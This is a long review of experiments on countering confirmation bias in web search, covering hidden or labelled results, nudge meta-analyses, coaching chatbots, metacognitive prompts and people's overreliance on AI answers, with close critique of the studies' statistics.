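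Among these 282 participants, agreeing results drew 58 per cent of clicks on the ordinary page, 55 per cent with random hiding and 34 per cent with targeted hiding. The overall effect was medium to large (f = 0.35). Agreeing results also made up 47 per cent of the results people marked as worth sharing with targeted hiding, compared with 66 per cent on the ordinary page.

These figures don't show that anyone thought about the warning. On the ordinary page, each agreeing result was about 1.4 times as likely to get a click as each opposing one. Targeted hiding left two agreeing and six opposing results in view. If people had skipped everything hidden and kept the same preference, the share of their clicks on agreeing results would have been

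(2 × 1.4) / (2 × 1.4 + 6) = 32 per cent

This is close to the observed 34 per cent. The hidden results received about a tenth of the clicks. Accounting for these raises the prediction to just under 40 per cent, which is still within the margin of error. The extra effort of uncovering a result could therefore explain the whole effect.

### Why the random condition is decisive

If a study hides only results that people agree with, a drop in clicks on those results could have two explanations. People may have read the warning, recognised their own bias and chosen to look at the other side, or they may have ignored whatever took an extra click to see.

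Hiding results at random helps show whether people skip hidden results because of the warning about confirmation bias or because viewing them takes effort. About half of the randomly hidden results contradicted the participant's opinion, so the warning was wrong for those results. People guided by the warning would have no reason to avoid them, while people avoiding effort would skip them as readily as correctly labelled ones.

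In the first study, hidden results made up a third of the page but received only about 10 per cent of clicks, whether the hiding was targeted or random. Anyone who controlled the hiding could therefore steer people away from any result, including ones they would benefit from reading. This is why Rieger and colleagues describe obfuscation as a possible means of manipulation.

In a follow-up, Rieger and colleagues separated the effect of labelling results from the effect of hiding them. They used the same topics with new search results and showed each of 307 people one of five pages. Two pages hid the labelled results, one with targeted labels and the other with random ones. Two others used the same labels but left the results visible, and the fifth was an ordinary page.

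| Page | Share of clicks on agreeing results |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% |
| Random results hidden and labelled | 56% |
| Agreeing results labelled but visible | 41% |
| Agreeing results hidden and labelled | 34% |

The display affected these clicks about as much as in the first study (f = 0.30), so the main finding held with new people and new articles. Labelled results received 12 per cent of clicks when they were hidden and 24 per cent when they were visible. The researchers report that visible labels reduced clicks when placed on agreeing results but not when placed on random ones, whereas hiding reduced clicks on both. They conclude that people can choose to search in a less biased way if a label prompts them to, and that search engines should avoid hiding results.

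The evidence for the difference between labels and hiding is only suggestive. A test of whether the effect of hiding depended on where the labels were gave a p-value of 0.02, above the threshold of 0.005 that the researchers had set because they were testing ten hypotheses. The fall from 53 to 41 per cent with visible labels is also uncertain, because a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.02 before allowing for the number of possible comparisons among five pages.

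The comparison is also weak because hiding a result both adds effort and removes information that a reflective person would need. A person who sees a label above a visible title can judge whether the label is right. When the result is hidden, they have to click the button to see whether the warning is mistaken. Some people may have thought about the warning and reasonably trusted it.

Even so, many people probably gave the warning little thought. On the pages with hidden results, 56 per cent of participants uncovered none of them. The figure was 68 per cent among people who tended to give the intuitive but wrong answer to short puzzles, and 47 per cent among those who tended to answer correctly.

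More people uncovered at least one hidden result when the hiding was targeted (52 per cent) than when it was random (35 per cent), though they couldn't tell from the labels which kind of hiding they had. One possible reason is that targeted hiding left few results in view that matched people's opinions, so those who wanted to read their own side had to uncover some.

To hide results that agree with a user's views, a search engine would also need data on those views. Rieger and colleagues note that storing people's political opinions for this purpose would conflict with European data protection law. They suggest intervening only after someone has opened several articles on the same side in one session. Their 2021 guidelines also require the user's consent, an explanation of why a result is hidden and an easy way to correct mistakes.

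### Labels that show which side a result takes

A stance label marks a search result as for, against or neutral on a question, without recommending what to read. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023), Wu, Draws and colleagues tested such labels on 203 people with strong opinions about atheism, school uniforms or intellectual property rights. Participants saw plain results, results with stance labels, or labelled results that also highlighted the words that had most influenced the labelling software.

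The researchers measured how varied each person's clicks were with the Shannon index:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's clicks that went to results of kind i, out of the three kinds. The index is 0 if all the clicks went to one kind, 0.69 if they were split equally between two, and 1.10 if split equally between all three.

Labels made clicks more varied (f = 0.28), but highlighting the words made no clear difference. The largest increase was on pages described as balanced, where the index rose from 0.24 without labels to about 0.6 with them. However, the first four results on these pages were all neutral, meaning they contained either no arguments or an equal number on each side. On the plain page, people often clicked these top results and scored close to 0. With labels, they clicked fewer neutral articles and more one-sided ones.

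Anyone who clicks only once also scores 0, even if the article they read covers both sides well. So a higher index doesn't necessarily mean that people learned more about the other side. The labels may have helped them avoid articles that gave a fair account of both sides.

Cau and Tintarev (2024), in *Navigating the Thin Line*, repeated the test with fewer neutral results at the top. They gave each of 257 people with strong opinions one of 40 rankings, which leaned slightly or more strongly against the person's view. Half of the participants saw stance labels.

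The index was 0.47 with the slight lean and 0.28 with the stronger one (f = 0.23), so more balanced rankings led to more varied reading. The index was lower on the more biased pages because people read more articles that opposed their own view, which could benefit someone who usually reads only their own side.

Stance labels had no clear effect in the planned analysis. The index was 0.43 with labels and 0.32 without them, but the p-value of 0.026 was above the corrected threshold of about 0.006. The p-value fell below that threshold only when the researchers left out 49 people who had not clicked on anything. This is a weaker test because the labels could have influenced who clicked, which would make the remaining groups no longer comparable.

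### Did the opposing results backfire?

Forty-nine people, 19 per cent of the sample, clicked nothing. About 65 per cent of them had seen the more biased pages, and some commented on how many results were "against". Cau and Tintarev suggest a backfire effect, in which the opposing results led people to give up the search.

In psychology, a backfire effect usually means that people hold a belief more firmly after seeing evidence against it. Leaving a page without clicking is a different outcome. The study asked for people's opinions before and after the search, but the paper bases its argument for a backfire effect on their search behaviour.

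The finding is weak evidence even for the claim that opposing results drive people away. If the kind of page had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in twenty. The analysis was also unplanned.

Rieger's two studies are a useful comparison because their pages had equal numbers of results on each side, in random order. After the other exclusions, about 17 per cent of people in the first study and 15 per cent in the second clicked on nothing. A rate of 19 per cent is therefore not unusual for paid participants who have to spend at least a minute on a page. Some of those who clicked on nothing may also have learned enough from the titles and summaries.

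Suggested questions can shorten a search too. Pothirattanachaikul's doctoral thesis, *A Study on Understanding and Encouraging Alternative Information Search*, tested "People also ask" boxes, which list questions above the results and reveal an answer when the user clicks on one. The aim was to make people consider information that did not fit their beliefs, such as evidence against a remedy they trusted. One experiment varied whether the first answer agreed with or contradicted the person's belief. Another added a question about an alternative remedy, either first or fourth in the list.

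According to Azzopardi's review, people searched less when the answer box contradicted their beliefs, but more when the ordinary results did. This may be because a short answer seems to settle the question, while a web page that contradicts people makes them want a second opinion. If so, designers who want people to search further should be cautious about putting the opposing view in an answer box.

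### Remedies that changed clicks but not opinions

Of these remedies, only the bias alerts have clear evidence of an effect on opinions. In the second obfuscation study, the type of page had no detectable effect on how much people changed their minds (p = 0.18). In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, opinions moved by an average of 1.1 to 1.3 points on a seven-point scale in all six conditions, with no convincing difference between them.

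Wu and colleagues recruited people at the two ends of the scale, who could only stay where they were or move towards the middle. Any carelessness or uncertainty in their second answer would therefore look like moderation, so their movement towards the middle doesn't show that searching made them more moderate.

Clicks may also be a poor guide to what changes people's minds. The opinions of people whom Rieger and colleagues excluded for clicking on nothing weakened by 1.0 points on average, compared with 0.8 among people who opened results. If titles and summaries alone can move opinions this much, or if people's answers vary this much anyway, a remedy that redirects clicks may have little effect on beliefs.

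The alerts were tested under easier conditions. Epstein's participants were choosing between politicians in an election that most of them could not vote in, and the biased ranking had a large effect on them, which left more for the alerts to reduce. Rieger's and Wu's participants already had firm opinions. Rieger's studies also used a balanced page, so the labels had no bias towards one side to counteract.

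It is also unclear which change in opinion would count as success. A vegetarian who has studied the arguments for years has little reason to change her mind after reading two more articles. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that nobody knows what mix of viewpoints a person should read. The right mix presumably depends on what that person already knows.

### The dispute over whether nudges work

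The search experiments belong to a much larger literature on nudges, and researchers disagree about how far to trust it. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 400 estimates of the effects of nudges on matters such as food, money and energy use. The average effect was d = 0.43, close to medium. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice, for example by setting a default or altering the effort required, had larger effects on average than those that provided information.

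The average effect across published studies is too high if studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Suppose ten teams test a useless label and only the two that get a positive result by chance publish. A reader who averages the published studies will conclude that the label works. Statisticians look for signs of this bias, such as small studies that report larger effects than big ones, and estimate what the average would have been if all the results had been published.

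Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data later in 2022 with a method that corrects for publication bias. The average effect fell to d = 0.04 (interval 0 to 0.14). After correction, the evidence pointed to no average effect for nudges that provide information and was inconclusive for structural nudges. But effects varied widely between studies, so Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges may still work.

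DellaVigna and Linos avoided much of this problem by obtaining the complete records of two American "nudge units", which test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute much of this gap to publication bias.

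This dispute does not overturn the main result on obfuscation. The researchers preregistered both studies, and the second found nearly the same effect as the first. By a rough calculation, targeted hiding reduced clicks on results that agreed with users' views by a d of about 0.7 or 0.8. An effect this large is plausible because the researchers counted clicks on the same links they had hidden. That is a much easier test for a nudge than sending someone a letter and checking months later whether they have paid their taxes.

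The evidence for labels is less secure. Labels are nudges that provide information, the kind that did badly after the correction, and their effects on clicks were smaller and less consistent. The bias alerts had a large effect in a big sample, but other researchers have not yet repeated the test with another election and some false alerts.

All these search experiments also lasted only one session. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people who see the same warning beside their results every day may stop reading it. Hiding results might stay effective for longer, because opening a hidden result always takes an extra click, but it is also the easiest remedy to misuse.

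## Teaching searchers instead of steering them

Warning labels and hidden results help only while a search engine uses them. A boost is an intervention that teaches or prompts a skill instead of steering a particular choice, such as a tip to find out who runs a website before believing it. Someone who has learned to do this can do it on any search engine or chatbot, even if its owner doesn't want them to. A boost also doesn't require the search engine to classify which side each page takes.

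Rieger, Bredius and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for the Whole Truth*, argue that nudges against confirmation bias can make people explore less and leave them feeling censored. A boost leaves every result where it was and lets the searcher decide what to read. *Seek and You Shall Find* (2026), a paper on a search companion, adds that the effects of nudges tend to fade once the nudges are removed, while those of boosts may persist.

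The main objection to boosts is that they take effort. Elsweiler (2026) acknowledges in *From Tool to Teacher* that they demand more attention than nudges and depend on people's motivation and prior knowledge. Someone who clicks the top link to save time is unlikely to stop for a lesson on why that can be a mistake, so boosts may mainly reach people who are already careful.

Elsweiler's review of earlier boosts found mixed results. In one experiment, tips during a task improved people's knowledge of search features, and the improvement was still present a week later. In another, people who could compare their searching with that of experts over five weeks wrote longer queries and used more advanced techniques. But people who know more features and write longer queries don't necessarily reach fewer wrong conclusions.

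### Tips for checking the news

Aslett and colleagues found in a series of experiments that checking a misleading article online can make people more likely to believe it. Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues reanalysed some of the data from those experiments in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025). They found that people who ended up believing an article had put more words from its headline into their queries, which may have led them to poor sources that repeated the same claims.

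The researchers then asked 200 Americans to check one misleading article each. Some saw no tip, and others saw a tip to use their own words, read the article's first paragraph, read all the search results before writing a query, or try several queries.

The only planned test compared the quality of the news sources in the results and found no effect (p = 0.93). Without a tip, 60 per cent of people recognised the article as misleading, compared with 78 per cent with the tip to read all the results and 51 to 57 per cent with the other three tips. With about 40 people per group, these differences are very uncertain.

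Elsweiler and colleagues suspect that overconfident people dismissed the tips as unnecessary. The advice may also have been weak. Each tip cited the success of "users in our pre-study", but the two about reading came from simulations in which a language model wrote the queries. In those simulations, using the headline and first paragraph instead of the full article raised the average source rating only from 94.1 to 95.3 out of 100.

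### A chatbot that coaches instead of answering

Markus Bink and colleagues, who had also run the featured snippet experiments, tested a more ambitious boost in *Can You Tell Me?*. Each of 261 people searched for the answer to one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help female subfertility, whether traction helps low back pain, or whether melatonin helps jet lag. According to Cochrane reviews, only melatonin works. Participants could write their own queries and open real web pages.

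One group saw ten plain links. Another saw the links and an AI overview that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. The last group saw the same kind of wrong overview and could talk to a chatbot that coached them in checking information. The chatbot taught lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources report about it, and a routine called SIFT (stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, trace claims to their origin). It would not answer the medical question and had no access to people's queries or results.

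| Measure | Plain links | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Right answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Published average of pages viewed | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| Pages viewed per person, counting everyone | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Average number of queries | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

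The wrong overview reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points (p < 0.001). People with the chatbot also did worse than those with plain links, but the p-value of 0.043 was above the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set for their four hypotheses. They describe the two groups' performance as matching, which is too generous because the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a deficit of about 28 points for the chatbot group.

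A better test of the coaching is to compare the two groups that had the wrong overview, since they differed only in whether they had the chatbot. People with the chatbot were right 9 percentage points more often. The paper reports no test of this gap, but a rough calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 points worse to 24 points better. An experiment would need nearly 500 people per group to detect a 9-point gap reliably, so the trial was too small to show whether the coaching worked.

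The planned tests also found no clear differences in confidence, page views or queries. The result for page views is misleading, because the published averages apparently leave out people who opened no pages. The averages are consistent with the 311 clicks in the data only if those people are excluded. When everyone is counted, people with the chatbot viewed fewer than half as many pages as people with plain links.

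### Time spent chatting instead of reading

Almost everyone who had the chatbot used it, and nearly all of them did so before searching. Their conversations averaged about three minutes, and the researchers had expected the whole study to take seven. Fewer than half of the group then opened a search result. Lateral reading requires opening other pages, so many participants discussed the skill without practising it.

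Bink and colleagues think this trade-off partly explains why accuracy didn't improve more. Across the whole trial, 62 per cent of people who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40 per cent of those who didn't. The share of people who opened a result was also 22 points lower with the chatbot than with the overview alone. If reading explained the entire accuracy gap, this drop in reading would have lowered the chatbot group's accuracy by about 5 points (0.22 × 0.22).

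Without that loss, the group might have reached 57 per cent, still well below the 66 per cent with plain links. The 5-point estimate is probably too high, because the people who opened results most often were in the plain-links group and had no wrong overview to mislead them.

More reading might not have helped much. Result summaries that answered only "yes" were about twice as common as those that answered only "no", but they received 93 first clicks, compared with 3 for the "no" summaries. Participants were right 89 per cent of the time about melatonin, but only 42 per cent about antioxidants and 33 per cent about traction.

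The conversations illustrate the objection about effort. One participant wrote that the chatbot "made me think rather than just searching without thinking". Another told it, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Some people asked the medical question directly, didn't get an answer and gave up after a single exchange.

### Prompts that made people more confident

A boost can also be added to an AI tool that does answer questions. In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) gave 146 Americans up to 25 minutes to research either whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to allow music during school exams, using a chatbot that searched the web. About half of the participants also saw a prompt every few minutes, which might suggest opening a source, asking a follow-up question or considering another perspective. If they were already doing what a prompt would recommend, they often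 saw praise instead.

To measure how varied someone's queries were, the researchers turned each query into a vector and calculated

variety = average of (1 − similarity between each query and c)

Here c is the average of that person's query vectors. The score is 0 for someone who asks the same thing repeatedly and rises as the queries cover more subjects.

On the music topic, average variety was 0.34 with prompts and 0.28 without (p = 0.045, d = 0.40). On the social media topic, it was 0.26 with prompts and 0.23 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Singh and colleagues suggest that prompts work better on less familiar and less controversial topics. But they didn't test whether the effect differed between the topics, and the two topics differ in many other ways.

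The score also tends to rise with the number of queries, since a single query always scores 0. On the music topic, people with prompts made 9.3 queries on average, compared with 6.0 for people without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but it may explain part of the extra variety.

Singh and colleagues detected no change in search time, typing time, time spent on other pages, number of queries, query length or clicks on sources. Prompts did make people more confident in their opinions (p = 0.035), which the researchers think may reflect deeper engagement with sources and more reflection. But people opened about 2.8 sources with prompts and 2.5 or 2.6 without, which is little evidence of deeper engagement. Both positive findings have p-values just below 0.05, and the study tested about ten outcomes, so either could be due to chance.

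### Is more confidence a benefit?

Confidence is useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that people who feel 80 per cent sure are right about 80 per cent of the time. In two experiments, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The wrong overview in the copilot trial greatly reduced accuracy but barely changed confidence, and in the earlier snippet experiment, people were as confident with incorrect snippets as with correct ones.

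Researchers can also interpret either a rise or a fall in confidence as an improvement. Bink and colleagues suggest that people with the chatbot may have been slightly less confident because they had a more accurate view of their own knowledge, although the difference in confidence was not statistically significant. Singh and colleagues treat higher confidence as a sign of better-grounded judgement. Neither interpretation is convincing without evidence that people's confidence came closer to matching their accuracy.

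Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the extra confidence was well calibrated. They tested what participants had learned but have not yet analysed the results. If people with prompts learned more than the others, their confidence will be easier to defend. Otherwise, the prompts may simply have reassured them, which seems possible because some of the prompts were praise.

### Humility on a questionnaire and in a search

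Intellectual humility is the awareness that one's knowledge is limited and one's beliefs may be wrong. It is an obvious target for a boost against confirmation bias, because people who accept that they may be wrong have more reason to read opposing views.

In *From Potential to Practice*, Rieger, Bredius and colleagues (2024) tested three short exercises. People read about the benefits of humility, filled in a questionnaire about their own, or did both. In a preliminary study of 240 people with strong opinions, the exercises raised self-reported humility by 0.20 to 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, while humility barely changed among people who answered questions about technology instead.

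In the main experiment, 299 people with strong opinions searched for information on a debated topic after doing one of the exercises, filling in the technology questionnaire or doing neither. Results that supported their opinions received between 32 and 38 per cent of clicks in all five groups, with no significant difference between groups (p = 0.81). The exercises also had no detectable effect on how long people searched, how many results they opened or how far down the list they went.

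Part of the preliminary result may not have been real, because people who have just read that humility is valuable have a reason to claim more of it. Rieger and colleagues had noted in their 2023 paper that questionnaires that measure humility are prone to this problem.

The main experiment was also a weak test, because there was hardly any confirmation bias to reduce. The page alternated between agreeing, opposing and neutral results, so people clicking at random would have chosen agreeing ones about a third of the time, and participants chose them at roughly that rate. The researchers say their ranking may have kept the bias low and suggest repeating the test on one-sided pages.

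Rieger and colleagues also asked people why they had clicked the results they chose. The 100 people who wanted to learn more, see both sides or find reputable sources went further down the list than the 57 who relied on the ranking, and spent 348 seconds searching, compared with 268. But the exercises did not make the first group's reasons more common. The researchers conclude that future boosts should be part of the search itself and give people a motive to search this way.

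### Explaining which AI answer is better

Another approach is to give people the information they need to judge an AI's answer. In Łajewska and Balog's *Trust Me on This* (2026), 21 paid online workers compared pairs of AI-written answers. The better answer in each pair drew on relevant documents, while the weaker one covered only part of the topic or came from the model's memory. Workers chose the answer they trusted more, then saw explanations of both answers' sources or coverage and chose again.

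Participants preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. Many explained in their comments that they had favoured the weaker answer because it seemed clearer or more practical.

This is a large change, but it doesn't show that anyone learned to judge answers. In the explanation beside a weaker answer, people might read that the answer had no traceable origin or see a list of what it left out, which almost told them which answer to choose. The explanations were also always true, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed false ones.

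Six of the workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The researchers also defined the "better" answer by how they had produced it, and they did not measure whether the workers ended up with more accurate beliefs.

### Does the chance to check end overreliance?

The harm done by an AI's mistakes may depend on whether people check its answers when they can easily do so. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. A button on each page opened a Google search, and participants could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

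Even though people could check the chatbot's answers, their odds of answering correctly were still about eight times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. Because the researchers randomised which of its answers were wrong, this is good evidence that people relied on the chatbot. It doesn't show how much the chance to check reduced their reliance, because everyone had that chance.

Whether people checked ordinary websites depended mostly on the person and hardly at all on the question. Eighty-two people visited them for all six questions, and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, which supports the objection that boosts may miss the people who most need them.

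Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict better answers. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, so a search could easily turn up a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake. People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted such tools more than usual. The people who used these tools more may have done better for other reasons.

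A friendlier style also seemed to increase reliance on the chatbot. Some participants saw answers with the same content but with emojis and an opening that called the question "amazing". They were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.03). This looks like a framing effect, although the difference was not significant when right and wrong answers were combined.

### When a boost reduces a bias

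Accuracy, confidence and search behaviour have to be measured separately. People who used the coaching chatbot wrote slightly more queries than people who had plain links, but they opened fewer pages and gave fewer correct answers. A change in queries or confidence alone doesn't show that a boost reduces a bias, because people's judgements may be no better.

On a known-answer task, a boost should reduce errors when the page is misleading without adding errors when it is accurate. The overview in Bink's study was always wrong, so a chatbot that merely taught people to distrust AI would have looked successful. Yazan and colleagues' data illustrate the danger of such distrust, because participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when it was wrong but worse when it was right.

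Suppose that AI overviews are right nine times out of ten. If coaching adds 9 points of accuracy when they are wrong but costs 2 points when they are right, overall accuracy changes by

0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.9 points

The coaching would therefore do slightly more harm than good.

On a debated topic such as zoos, a boost against order effects should shrink the gap in opinion between people who read the same articles in opposite orders. Its success should not depend on whether people become more or less favourable to zoos, or more or less confident.

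A boost should also work after the lesson ends, since this is the main advantage its supporters claim over nudges. Bink and colleagues tested people only while the chatbot was on the screen. Rieger and colleagues planned to observe later searches but dropped the idea when the first session showed no effect.

A stronger experiment would teach a random half of the participants to check sources and give the other half an unrelated lesson. A week later, everyone would answer new questions on a different search engine that showed some correct overviews and some wrong ones. Because the lesson would come a week before the search, it would no longer take time away from it. The analysis would include everyone offered the lesson, even those who ignored it, so that the result accounted for people who don't make the effort a boost requires.
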